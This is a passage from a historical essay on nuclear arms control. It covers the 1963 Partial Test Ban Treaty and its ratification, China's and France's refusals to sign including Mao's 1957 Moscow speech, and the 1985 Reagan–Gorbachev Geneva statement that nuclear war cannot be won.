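Kennedy's officials expected the ban to benefit the United States. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had advised in 1958 that a halt to testing would leave the country ahead in nearly every class of weapon. In July 1962 McNamara told Kennedy that even a comprehensive ban would probably favour the United States, and that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let it keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. After the Moscow talks he assured Adenauer that the treaty would leave America with a technology "which the Soviets will never be able to obtain".

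Both leaderships could sign because each thought the treaty left it in a good enough position. Khrushchev told Harriman that the two countries were "more or less equal". The American Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that the Soviet Union led in very large weapons, but by McNamara's reasoning the United States led in small ones with high yields. The Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 had also reduced the disadvantage Usachev complained of, which may be why Khrushchev accepted a limit in 1963 that he had rejected in September 1961.

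Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, find that since 1945 Americans had wanted both to build nuclear weapons and to control them. The partial ban let them do both.

Khrushchev talked more about money than about anything else on 15 July. He planned to spend 5.8 billion roubles on fertiliser plants and to cut spending on missiles whatever happened in the talks. He complained that his generals had already asked to spend the savings on other weapons. The test ban could not save him much, since underground tests cost more. He hoped to save money through a freeze on military budgets, which he proposed at the same meeting. Calmer relations with the West would have made such cuts easier to defend at home.

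### The price of ratification

The Joint Chiefs could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. In April 1963 they had told McNamara that only energetic testing "in all environments" could give the United States superiority in nuclear weapons. On 9 July, when their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, questioned the value of an atmospheric ban, Kennedy told him the issue was settled.

On 12 August the Joint Chiefs endorsed the treaty on four conditions: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better instruments for watching other countries. Carl Kaysen, a White House official who had gone to Moscow with Harriman, later called this a "high price". The government spent between $1.6 billion and $3 billion keeping ships, aircraft and staff ready for atmospheric tests until 1993. The Joint Chiefs warned that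 "euphoria in the world" might weaken the West's vigilance, but they counted the damage to relations between Moscow and Beijing among the treaty's benefits.

Edward Teller, a physicist and former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, led the scientific opposition. Kennedy replied with a public campaign and was careful not to promise too much. A paper published by the International Atomic Energy Agency counts 13 limitations of the treaty in his message to the Senate. He also checked the wording for phrases that opponents might twist. The campaign worked, and the Senate approved the treaty by a wide margin, but because of the promises to the Joint Chiefs, the United States would test underground more energetically than before.

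Both superpowers continued testing underground for almost three decades after the treaty. A critic in The New York Review of Books wrote that weapons designers had learned to do nearly all their work through underground tests, including developing missiles with several warheads. He called the treaty a lost opportunity to curb the arms race.

The historian Vojtech Mastny (2008) suggests in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty* that the treaty may also have been a missed chance for détente, a wider easing of the rivalry. Khrushchev had offered more than a test ban. Western governments put aside his proposed non-aggression pact because it might imply recognition of East Germany, which alarmed Adenauer's government, as Time's *Ring-Around-the-Rockets* reported that summer. Macmillan was more willing to explore. Harriman (1963), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, reported that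 Macmillan told him on 12 July that he wanted a test ban free of other issues but would press for a summit if there was no other way to get a ban. Khrushchev admitted that the pact "would yield little in terms of specifics". His proposals for a budget freeze and control posts might have mattered more, but nobody tested how serious he was about them.

### Compliance since 1963

The three original parties have not tested in the atmosphere since the treaty came into force. Kimball and Boese count 124 parties, and the total has since reached 126. China and France never joined. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern seas. Some analysts attribute it to a test by Israel or South Africa, both of which had joined the treaty, but no one has proved this.

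Some underground tests vented gas and dust, so the superpowers' disputes concerned the treaty's rule against letting debris cross a border. American officials asked Moscow for an explanation after a Soviet explosion in January 1965 sent debris abroad, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of violations. American tests leaked too, notably one in Nevada in December 1970, and Moscow also complained. Neither government treated a leak as a reason to leave the treaty, because small leaks gave no military advantage and withdrawal would have brought back the fallout.

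The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also prohibits underground explosions, but it has not entered into force, and the United States and China have not ratified it. On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the American military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Vladimir Putin then asked Russian officials to draw up proposals on preparing for tests. An underground explosion by either country would comply with the 1963 treaty as long as no radioactive debris crossed that country's borders. The immediate threat is therefore to the informal halt in underground testing that the major nuclear powers have kept since the 1990s.

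### How much survival explains

The evidence that survival was a motive is stronger for the Americans than for the Soviets. Eisenhower and McNamara privately said that an unlimited arms race was more dangerous than an imperfect ban, and Kennedy made large concessions to his own military to get one. Khrushchev talked about annihilation to foreigners he wanted to impress, and then told them that the ban would not prevent war. A CIA briefing of 30 July 1963 on his possible motives emphasised the spread of nuclear weapons, China, and an easing of tension in Europe that would let him cut defence spending. Fear of war may lie behind the first and third, but the briefing is an American guess about Soviet motives.

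The concessions that the leaders refused to make are also evidence of their motives. In January 1963 the two sides were apparently only two inspections apart on a comprehensive ban, which would have slowed the arms race far more than the partial one. Khrushchev would not let in two more teams of foreigners, and Kennedy would not ask the Senate to accept three visits. Other details might still have prevented agreement, but leaders who believed that the ban was essential to their countries' survival would probably have settled a difference that small. They evidently saw it as one useful step among several, which concerns about secrecy and votes could outweigh.

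A shared interest in survival probably explains why two hostile governments kept returning to a test ban after the U-2 affair, the Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis, but it does not explain the treaty's terms. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water because the public was alarmed about fallout, and the dispute over inspectors ended because instruments abroad could detect tests in those places. China probably had some influence on Khrushchev's timing, since he made his offer just before Soviet and Chinese delegates met in Moscow, and his negotiators finished the treaty soon after that meeting failed.

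## China's refusal of the test ban

China refused to sign the test ban and called it a fraud. It faced the same weapons as the governments that signed, and it had none of its own until October 1964, so fear of nuclear war gave it as much reason to sign as any of them. Its refusal suggests that this fear was not enough to bring a government into the treaty.

There are two plausible explanations for China's refusal. Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, may not have believed that a nuclear war would be fatal, in which case he did not see the danger as Kennedy and Khrushchev did. Or China may have wanted its own bomb before it accepted limits on testing, as we would expect of a state that is behind. Both could be true, but they imply different things for other rivals. If China refused because of Mao's beliefs, agreement depends on convincing leaders that the danger is real. If it refused because it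 was behind, a leader could fully accept the danger and still refuse.

### What Mao said in Moscow

On 18 November 1957, Mao spoke in Moscow to delegates from more than sixty communist parties. The Soviet Union had launched the first two artificial satellites that autumn, and Mao told them that socialism had left the West behind for good. He then considered what would happen if the West started a nuclear war.

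Two texts of the speech exist, and they differ in tone and in several details. A Russian archive holds the interpreter's version, which the historian Sergey Radchenko translated into English as *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (Mao, 1957). Mao also edited a Chinese version, which appears in English as *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (Mao, 1957). In both, he estimated that a war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or perhaps half. He said that imperialism would be gone, the survivors would all live under socialism, and the population would grow back.

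| Point | Interpreter's version | Mao's edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Half of humanity dying | "very scary", but "would not be that bad" | Possible "if the worst came to the worst" |
| Whom he had debated | Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, "more pessimistic than I" | An unnamed foreign statesman |
| If the West attacks | China would stop construction, "try [our] forces" and build later | China wants peace, but would fight to the finish and build later |
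| Likelihood of war | No forecast in this passage | War will not break out, because socialism is stronger |

The editing removed the most callous phrase and added a wish for peace, but it kept the central claim that socialism would survive and win. In both versions, China fights only if the West attacks, and Mao wants fifteen years of peace, after which he thinks nobody would dare to fight the socialist countries. The interpreter's version is closer to what the delegates heard, but Mao spoke in Chinese, so some of its bluntness may come from the interpreter.

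Mao's projection that 1,350 million survivors would double in number in fifty years required growth of about 1.4% a year, which many countries managed in the 1950s. But those countries had working farms, hospitals and cities, and Mao did not explain how a devastated world would grow as fast.

UPI's *Mao's theory on atomic bomb* (1964) reported that Mao had made a similar remark to a Yugoslav visitor in 1957, asking "What if they killed 300 million of us?" and answering that many people would still be left. The account is second-hand, and UPI noted that he had never said it in public.

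### Conviction, bravado or a defence against threats

Zhao (2026), a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, writes in the essay *The Bomb is Back* that Mao was sincerely willing to contemplate a war that killed half of humanity if it brought socialism total victory, and that this alarmed Khrushchev. Mao's conduct in 1962 is consistent with this view. His party's newspaper attacked Moscow's settlement with Washington over Cuba and backed Castro, who wanted to keep the Soviet nuclear weapons.

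But Mao's opinion was less unusual in 1957 than it later sounded. He was adding casualty figures to a doctrine that Soviet leaders had defended against Malenkov less than three years earlier.

Some of it was also bravado for his audience. Mao complained that people in the communist parties still believed in American strength, and he listed ten pieces of evidence that the West was losing. Because he wanted to change their minds, he had little reason to dwell on how bad a nuclear war would be.

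The third reading is that Mao was trying to blunt American threats. He had called the atom bomb a paper tiger in 1946, and Zhao compares this to Stalin's remark that atomic bombs frighten only people with weak nerves. Leaders without the bomb talked this way so that Washington would not feel free to exploit its monopoly. On 28 January 1955, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Mao on the Bomb* (2014), Mao told the Finnish ambassador that American "atomic blackmail" would not intimidate the Chinese people, because China was too large and populous for the United States to annihilate. Around the same time his government decided to spend scarce money on building a bomb, which suggests that China's leaders thought the weapon important.

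*China versus the United States*, a chapter on the years of American nuclear monopoly, gives many examples of this private caution. In October 1950 Mao hesitated for days before sending troops to Korea. He told the Soviet ambassador that intervention might have "extremely serious consequences", and he halted the troops when Stalin seemed to withdraw his promise of air cover. His government moved machinery inland from the coast, sent nuclear specialists to the front to prepare the troops, and built shelters against atomic attack. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan's Nationalist government in 1954 and 1958, it chose targets near its own coast and tried not to draw the Americans into a larger fight.

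This evidence counts against the idea that Mao was indifferent to nuclear war, because a government that had dismissed the danger would not have dug shelters. It counts less against the idea that he expected China to survive one, since a leader can dread losing 300 million people and still expect the country and the party to survive. In terms of the worked example, Mao probably assigned nuclear war a higher value than Kennedy did, but a much lower one than his speech implied.

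Mao's view of nuclear weapons may also have been out of date. He first called the atom bomb a paper tiger before 1950 and never dropped the phrase. *China versus the United States* gives the combined yield of the American arsenal as about 10 megatons in 1950 and more than 17,500 in 1957.

### The Chinese case in 1963

The dispute over the test ban grew out of a wider quarrel between the Chinese and Soviet Communist parties. *The Great Debate* (Foreign Languages Press, 2022) reprints their letters. On 9 March 1963 the Chinese party accepted a Soviet proposal for talks and offered to stop replying in public to Soviet attacks for the time being. But both sides were publishing their grievances again by July, when Deng Xiaoping, the Chinese party's general secretary, led a delegation to Moscow. Deng attacked Soviet policy on a range of issues, and the talks broke up on 20 July without agreement.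 Five days later, also in Moscow, the test ban negotiators finished their treaty. Beijing had already warned Moscow not to accept limits on nuclear weapons on China's behalf.

The Chinese government replied on 31 July that it was "unthinkable" for China to be a party to "this dirty fraud", as quoted in a hostile review in the Taiwanese magazine Taiwan Today. It objected that the treaty separated an end to testing from a ban on the weapons themselves, and so made it legal for three powers to go on making, storing and using them. On 7 August, China's ambassador in Warsaw, Wang, repeated the argument to his American counterpart at the 116th meeting in a series that the two governments held there in place of normal diplomatic relations. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), he said the treaty allowed the United States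 to continue testing underground while "binding hands of peace-loving countries".

China proposed a much larger programme in place of the test ban. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, every country would promise not to use, make, test, trade or store nuclear weapons, and would destroy those it had. As first steps, governments would close all foreign military bases, bring home nuclear weapons stationed abroad, stop exporting weapons and designs, and end all tests, including those underground. These steps also included setting up nuclear-free zones, one of which would cover Asia and the Pacific, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. On 2 August, Premier Zhou Enlai proposed a conference on the plan in a letter to the world's heads of government, printed in Peking Review (1963).

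The Chinese criticism was partly right. The treaty did leave the arms race running, as Khrushchev had told Harriman, and it was harder on latecomers than on the three powers that had already carried out hundreds of tests in the atmosphere. But China had no nuclear weapons to give up when it called for total disarmament. If the superpowers had accepted, China would have escaped the American threat without giving up any weapons of its own. They were certain to refuse, and their refusal gave China a justification for building its own bomb. The Chinese Government (1964) made this argument after its first test, saying that China would not have needed to develop nuclear weapons if others had agreed to abolish them.

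### The promised sample

China's most damaging accusation was that Moscow had broken a secret promise. On 15 August 1963 the Chinese government revealed that the two countries had signed an agreement on "new technology for national defense" on 15 October 1957. It said that on 20 June 1959 the Soviet government had torn up the agreement and refused to give China a sample atomic bomb and the data for making one. It described the refusal as a gift to Eisenhower before Khrushchev's visit to the United States that September.

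Clemens, writing in 1965, was cautious about this. The Chinese had not published the agreement and had said only that it concerned national defence, so Moscow might have violated its spirit but not its terms. However, Moscow did not deny the story, and complained that China was revealing and distorting defence secrets, which comes close to admitting that the secrets existed. Later accounts generally accept that Moscow promised the sample. ZNetwork's *China Russia and the Bomb*, for example, lists a prototype bomb, missiles and technical data among the things the Russians agreed to supply. The Chinese named their own bomb project 596, after the year and month of Moscow's refusal.

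Khrushchev's reasons for changing his mind about giving China a bomb bear on what Mao believed. Zhao says that Mao's recklessness alarmed him. That is likely part of the answer, but Khrushchev's refusal came nineteen months after the Moscow speech. In between, China had shelled the offshore islands and, by its own account, rejected Soviet demands that would have put it under Soviet military control. Khrushchev also wanted better relations with Washington. Historians disagree about how far ideas caused the wider split. ISSF's *Roundtable IX 25*, a discussion among six scholars of a book by Lorenz Lüthi, records his argument that Mao's growing ideological radicalism drove the two countries apart, and several of the reviewers had reservations about giving ideology the central role. In any case, if Mao was bluffing to deter his enemies, the bluff probably contributed to Khrushchev's decision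 to withhold the bomb.

### The Soviet replies

Moscow answered in the open letter of July, then in government statements of 21 August and 21 September. The last of these, the Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963), printed the interpreter's version of Mao's remarks beside the softened version that Beijing had quoted. The Soviet quotation matches the archive text almost exactly. But Moscow went beyond the records when it treated Mao's phrase about trying our forces as a call for war, because he had made it conditional on a Western attack.

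The Chinese government had explained that Mao was answering people who claimed that mankind would perish, a claim it called pessimistic and "full of despair". It said the real question was whether to resist American nuclear blackmail or surrender to it. This explanation supports the reading that Mao was trying to blunt threats, but it came from a government defending itself six years after he spoke. The Soviet government replied that it was dangerous even to argue over whether half of mankind or all of it would die, because a leader who expected "only" half to die might be willing to risk a war.

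The Soviet government also reported that when a Czechoslovak journalist said a nuclear war could wipe out his whole nation of 13 million, a member of the Chinese Central Committee answered that small socialist countries would have to put the interests of the whole camp first. Moscow is the only source for this exchange, but Mao did base his confidence on China's size. Leaders of a vast rural country could imagine surviving an attack that leaders in Prague could not, so even allies did not share the danger equally.

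Moscow pointed out that Mao had signed a communist manifesto in 1957 that called for an immediate end to nuclear tests as a first step, and that China had endorsed a similar demand in 1960. Chinese policy had evidently changed once a ban became likely. Moscow added that China's disarmament programme copied earlier Soviet proposals, and that by September China had reduced its demand to a ban on using nuclear weapons.

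Moscow's strongest argument was that China did not need a bomb because Soviet missiles protected the whole socialist camp. It quoted Mao as saying in September 1958 that China need not make such expensive weapons itself. The quotation was awkward for Beijing but not conclusive, since Chinese spokesmen had indicated four months earlier that China planned to make them. Soviet leaders also warned that a Chinese bomb would encourage the United States to arm West Germany and Japan.

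The Chinese no longer trusted the Soviet Union to protect them from nuclear attack. During the Taiwan crisis of 1958, Khrushchev had warned Eisenhower that he would answer a nuclear attack on China with Soviet weapons. Mao thanked him warmly at the time, but in 1963 the Chinese government said that Khrushchev had made the threat only after it was clear that no nuclear war would follow. Soviet leaders thought this ungrateful, and it probably was, but the doubt was reasonable, since few governments would risk their own cities for an ally.

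The Chinese party published its fullest reply, "Two Different Lines on the Question of War and Peace", on 19 November 1963, as the fifth of nine essays answering the Soviet open letter. It accused Soviet leaders of making a fetish of nuclear weapons and of using the fear of them to hold back revolutions. The essay did not welcome war, and the party had already argued in its March letter that the way to prevent a world war was to strengthen the socialist countries and support revolutions against imperialism. Mao and Khrushchev both claimed to be preventing nuclear war, but they disagreed about whether bargaining with the United States made it less likely.

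### France refused too

Charles de Gaulle also rejected the treaty, though he shared none of Mao's doctrine. France was an American ally that had exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and had yet to build a hydrogen bomb. At a press conference on 29 July 1963, two days before the Chinese statement, de Gaulle said that the Moscow agreement would not stop France from equipping itself with nuclear weapons, and that it left the two superpowers able to destroy the world. He doubted that an American president would sacrifice American cities to save Paris, much as the Chinese doubted Khrushchev. His planned force was small, so it could deter the Soviet Union only if Soviet leaders considered even a few bombs on their cities an intolerable loss. French strategy therefore depended on the belief that nuclear war would be a catastrophe.

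The two countries' nuclear programmes followed a similar course.

| Step | France | China |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test | February 1960 | October 1964 |
| First hydrogen bomb test | August 1968 | June 1967 |
| Last test in the atmosphere | September 1974 | October 1980 |
| Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1992 | March 1992 |
| Last nuclear test | January 1996 | July 1996 |

The comparison suggests that a government could refuse the ban without sharing Mao's beliefs. The worked example also shows this. If signing meant giving up any prospect of a reliable bomb, the cautious leadership might put its loss of position at 0.2 instead of 0.05. This exceeds the 0.15 it gains from restraint, so it would refuse even though it feared war as much as anyone. China and France also had less to gain from signing than the table in that example implies, because most of the danger came from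 the superpowers, whose restraint made everyone safer whether or not China and France joined.

Still, the French case does not prove that Mao's beliefs made no difference in China. A Chinese leader who was more frightened of nuclear war might have bargained for a Soviet guarantee or accepted a delay, though nobody offered China a place at the talks. Mao's doctrine and China's weakness both favoured refusal, so we cannot tell from the refusal alone which mattered more. The Indian case does not settle the question either. Nehru, the pessimist in Mao's anecdote, signed at once, but India was years from a first test and gave up little by signing.

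China's refusal shows that a government can face the threat of nuclear destruction and still reject an agreement that others justify by the need to survive. The test ban survived because China and France had little effect on the immediate nuclear balance, so the superpowers could tolerate their tests. An agreement that one determined outsider could ruin would have been much more likely to fail.

### China after its first bomb

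China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The same day it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances", and called for a world conference at which the nuclear powers would promise not to use them. China gave up little by making this pledge, because a country with one tested device and no missiles to carry it could not gain from striking first. The pledge also showed that Beijing did not want others to take Mao's remarks as a plan.

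Chinese leaders went on preparing for nuclear war. In 1969, after border clashes with Soviet troops, Mao feared a Soviet strike and led the drafting of an order for the army to prepare for one. He kept the arsenal small, saying there was no point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". Zhao reads this as a judgement about money, not as evidence that Mao had a special understanding of nuclear weapons.

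After Mao died in 1976, Deng gave priority to economic growth. His government ended work on two kinds of battlefield warhead and decided not to deploy a neutron bomb it had developed, judging that commanders might use such weapons too readily. China stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1980 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The treaty allows the five countries that tested before 1967 to keep nuclear weapons, while all other members promise not to acquire them. China had long condemned this treaty too for protecting a monopoly, but it joined as one of the five, and its diplomats now present non-proliferation as a pillar of the treaty, as in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Director-General of the Department of Arms*.

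Both explanations can account for this change, since Deng abandoned Mao's expectation of war at about the time that the Chinese arsenal became dependable. Weakness was probably the more important cause, because China tested in the atmosphere for four years after Mao's death, and France, which had no Maoist doctrine to abandon, changed its policy in much the same way. The Chinese government gave a similar reason when it suspended all testing on 30 July 1996, after 46 tests. It mentioned that it had by then built an effective nuclear force for self-defence, according to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*.

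Chinese leaders now use language that Mao rejected in 1957. President Xi Jinping has said that nuclear weapons cannot be used, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024) restates that position. In 2022 China joined the other four recognised nuclear powers in a declaration against nuclear war. Over the same period China has expanded its arsenal, from about 200 warheads in 2019 to 600 by 2025, according to American estimates cited by Zhao. Other governments cannot verify China's promise not to strike first, and even Chinese officials may not know what it covers. In 2019 the foreign ministry's head of arms control told a conference that launching on warning of an attack would be incompatible with the pledge, apparently unaware that the Chinese military was developing that capability.

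## The 1985 Reagan–Gorbachev statement

Ronald Reagan first said "A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in 1982, when he was trying to calm American protesters. The sentence became the best-known line of the statement he issued with Gorbachev in November 1985, and the declaration that China joined in 2022 repeats it. The 1985 statement did not stop any weapon or test, so its value as evidence depends on what the two governments did before and after agreeing to it.

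### Reagan's sentence, 1982–1984

Early in Reagan's presidency, some of his officials argued that the United States needed ways to fight a limited or prolonged nuclear war. Otherwise, they said, a president under attack could only do nothing or commit national suicide, and Moscow might doubt that he would retaliate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* describes the public backlash. Critics feared that making nuclear war seem less catastrophic would make someone more likely to start one. When a reporter asked Reagan in March 1982 if such a war was winnable, he answered that "everybody would be a loser". In a radio address on 17 April, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", the words later used in the 1985 statement, and told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them (Reagan Library, 1982).

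In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner credits the protesters with this change in rhetoric. He says the administration was even more worried about Western Europe, where it planned to install new nuclear missiles and was running a large publicity campaign to defend the plan. Meanwhile, planning for a protracted nuclear war continued out of public view. In May *The New York Times* reported on Pentagon guidance that American forces should be able to "prevail" in such a war.

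Reagan may still have meant what he said. In *Reagan's Secret War*, Anderson and Anderson date his first recorded public wish to abolish nuclear weapons to 23 March 1982, before the radio address but during the same period of protest. His private letter to Gorbachev in March 1985 is better evidence, because by then he had won his last election and the protests had faded. In it he wrote of "our common ultimate goal of eliminating nuclear weapons".

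The two governments grew more afraid of each other in 1983. In March Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and proposed a defence against ballistic missiles, and in September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In the exercise Able Archer, from 7 to 11 November, NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-armed aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. An American intelligence review concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without meaning to, but some historians who have studied Warsaw Pact records doubt that Soviet leaders expected an attack.

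Reagan repeated the sentence to the Japanese parliament on 11 November 1983. The Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* (2019) calls this its first use, but he had used it in the radio address nineteen months earlier. Able Archer ended the same day as the speech in Japan, and Reagan learned only later that the exercise had alarmed the Soviets, so he cannot have been responding to that alarm. A year before, in a speech held by the Reagan Library, he had credited Soviet leaders with "a sober view of nuclear war" and said they were very unlikely to attack a strong America. He had not considered that they might expect America to attack them. According to the Stimson Center, he began to see that they might late in 1983, around the time he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear strike on Kansas City.

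In his State of the Union speech of January 1984, Reagan addressed the sentence to the Soviet people. He added that the only value of nuclear weapons was in making sure nobody used them, and asked whether it would not be better to do away with them entirely. The war scare probably gave Reagan a reason to say the sentence to Moscow, though the sentence did not originate with it.

### A summit without a draft

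The Politburo chose Gorbachev as General Secretary on 11 March 1985. Two weeks later he wrote to Reagan that their countries had a common interest in preventing nuclear war, which would be catastrophic for both. He suggested that a meeting need not end with major documents. The National Security Archive reports that, unlike at earlier summits, nobody drafted a final statement before the two leaders met in Geneva, because the Americans objected. Reagan explained there that he disliked prearranged communiqués and wanted to present the meeting as part of a continuing process.

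The Reagan Library's *Geneva Meeting Memoranda of Conversation* (2026) contains American notes of nine conversations. On the first morning, alone with Reagan and the interpreters, Gorbachev said that they needed to find "a formula" on war and peace, and that people would call them irresponsible if they went home without one. In the full session that followed, he said he agreed with Reagan's recent declaration that nuclear war must never be fought. That declaration supplied the words for the joint statement Gorbachev wanted. Neither man discusses the sentence again in the notes.

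Gorbachev also gave reasons to cooperate other than survival. He told Reagan that fear of mutual destruction existed, but that the two countries had also cooperated in trade and culture without changing their systems. He argued that both economies would do better if they could move resources out of arms, since a military job cost three times as much to create as a civilian one. *Geneva to Moscow*, a chapter on the four summits of 1985 to 1988, explains Gorbachev's foreign policy largely by the cost of the arms race, which was bankrupting vital parts of the Soviet economy.

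At dinner that evening, Reagan said that people would unite if they learned that aliens were approaching on Halley's Comet to attack the Earth. His example of an outside threat fits the idea of a common aversion, but it leaves out what made the superpowers' problem hard. Each superpower was the source of the other's danger, and anything that protected one might threaten the other.

### The quarrel over missile defence

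Reagan's March 1983 proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on stopping missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had limited each side to very small defences to preserve deterrence. Reagan thought it uncivilised to keep the peace by threatening civilians. He compared a missile defence to the gas masks that countries had kept after they banned poison gas, and said it would protect everyone against "a mad man" with a bomb. He promised to share the technology, open American laboratories to Soviet scientists, and not deploy a defence until the other side could too.

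Gorbachev replied that no shield could stop a full attack, because the attacker could always add more missiles. But a shield might stop the few missiles a country had left after being struck first, so he concluded that it made sense only for a government planning to strike first. He also warned that such a system would have to work so fast that computers would make the important decisions while political leaders sat in bunkers.

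Each leader asked the other to trust him but would not do the same in return. Gorbachev asked why he should believe the American promise to share SDI when Washington did not believe his promise never to use nuclear weapons first. He also pointed out that the Americans did not share their best technology even with their allies. On the second day he asked Reagan several times, interrupting his answers, why he would not believe that the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan said that no president could tell Americans to rely on his personal faith instead of a sound defence.

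By then both men accepted that nobody could win a nuclear war with the weapons of 1985, but they disagreed about whether new technology could change this. Reagan hoped that defences would make both countries safe, while Gorbachev feared that they would let the United States fight a nuclear war and survive. Two countries share a danger only while both are vulnerable to it, so the men could agree on the statement and still quarrel over SDI, because it was the one programme that might make the statement untrue.

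### The overnight text

On the second afternoon the leaders told their foreign ministers to look for an acceptable document. *Cold War*, an extract from the memoirs of Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, describes a night of bargaining that nearly failed when Soviet negotiators refused to sign a cultural agreement unless the Americans accepted their terms on air services. At dinner, Shultz complained angrily to the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Georgy Korniyenko, in front of Gorbachev. The talks resumed at midnight, and Assistant Secretary of State Rozanne Ridgway had a text by six in the morning.

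State Department historians found no formal record of her negotiation with the Soviet diplomat Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, so it is not clear who put the sentence into the draft. Shultz recalls only that it came "right out of an earlier Reagan speech".

| Subject | What Gorbachev wanted | What Reagan wanted | What the statement contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, the unratified 1979 treaty on long-range arms | A renewed commitment to it | No such commitment | Nothing |
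| Missile defence | A ban on space weapons and a strict reading of the ABM Treaty | Freedom to continue research | An earlier shared aim "to prevent an arms race in space" |
| Long-range nuclear arms | Cuts of half, if both banned space weapons | Cuts of half, whatever happened to SDI | The "principle" of 50% cuts, "appropriately applied" |
| Medium-range missiles | A separate agreement, with questions about British and French missiles | A separate agreement leading to their elimination | The "idea" of an interim agreement |
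| Nuclear war | A joint formula | His own earlier sentence | The sentence |

Gorbachev thus failed to get his main demands. He told the Soviet parliament that while Reagan was on his way to Geneva, a letter had become public in which the American defence secretary begged Reagan not to reaffirm the SALT and ABM treaties. Reagan also got less than he had asked for. That afternoon he had read out a draft in which the two sides "will" make the cuts and conclude the interim agreement, but the final text only calls for early progress on them. The two sides still disagreed over which weapons to count, and the phrase "appropriately applied" left this unresolved. When Shultz said that the statement was the product of give and take, Korniyenko answered that the Soviet side had done all the giving.

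Alongside the sentence on nuclear war, the two sides promised that they "will not seek to achieve military superiority". This should have been the more demanding commitment, but the leaders had no agreed way to measure superiority. Reagan said the United States was still behind, with 2.4 million men under arms against the Soviet Union's 5.4 million, and that Moscow had added 6,000 warheads since the first SALT agreement. Gorbachev said that the two sides were equal and that the Americans had more nuclear weapons. Because Reagan regarded his build-up as catching up, he could promise not to seek superiority and still continue it.

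### Two wordings

The Russian version differs from the English. JPRS's *Worldwide Report* (1985), an American government translation of Soviet texts, renders it as an understanding that nuclear war "must never be unleashed" and that there can be no winners in it. To unleash a war is to start one, so the Russian wording was consistent with Soviet policy, which promised not to use nuclear weapons first but threatened to answer an attack. The English "must never be fought", taken literally, also rules out retaliation, on which deterrence depends. American officials did not take it literally, but the British and French later objected to the sentence partly because of its literal meaning.

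The sentence was hard to reconcile with part of each side's military planning. If nobody can win a nuclear war, American plans to prevail in one have no purpose once it starts, though planners could answer that the plans helped convince Moscow that it could not win either, and they kept them. On the Soviet side, the sentence contradicted the old thesis that socialism would survive a nuclear war and triumph. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Reagan and Gorbachev* (2018) notes that the Soviet military had until then focused on preparing to win. Soviet political leaders had already moved away from the thesis, and Leonid Brezhnev said publicly in 1981 that only someone bent on suicide would start a nuclear war in the hope of winning it. Gorbachev therefore endorsed a position his predecessors had largely accepted, but he did so jointly with an American president.

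### New thinking

Gorbachev went further than his predecessors in the reasons he gave. He opened his report to the Supreme Soviet on 27 November 1985 by saying that civilisation and life itself were at stake. Thirty years earlier, the party had cited a similar remark by Malenkov as one of its reasons for removing him. Gorbachev also said that governments must rise above narrow interests and recognise a collective responsibility, and that the two countries had no alternative but to learn to live together.

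In 1963 the Soviet party had defended peace as a class interest, because the bomb would kill workers along with capitalists. Gorbachev's "new thinking" put human survival before class interest, and he made this explicit in speeches and a book over the next two years. The difference matters because a communist who avoids war for the sake of the working class should still want every advantage short of war. Gorbachev told the Supreme Soviet that he would not want the strategic balance to shift even in the Soviet Union's favour, because this would make the other side more suspicious and the situation less stable. Schelling had argued much the same in 1960.

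The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who had been with the delegation in Geneva, told the same session that survival was a "sphere of common interests" on which the two systems could build their security. He still expected socialism to win by example. Gorbachev did not immediately give up the class struggle either. He told Reagan that the Soviet Union openly supported "progressive movements" abroad, as its party programme said. The new thinking also had opponents in Moscow. In August 1988 Yegor Ligachev, a senior Politburo member, publicly insisted that relations between states were still class relations.

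### Whether the statement changed anything

There is a good case that the statement did little to restrain either side. In May 1986, six months after it was issued, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe the limits of SALT II, and the country exceeded them that November. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986. Reagan and Gorbachev met again at Reykjavik in October 1986 and nearly agreed on enormous cuts, but failed because Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory. Duke Today's *The Geneva Cold War Summit* (2015) credits the 1985 statement with signalling the end of the nuclear arms race, which overstates its effect.

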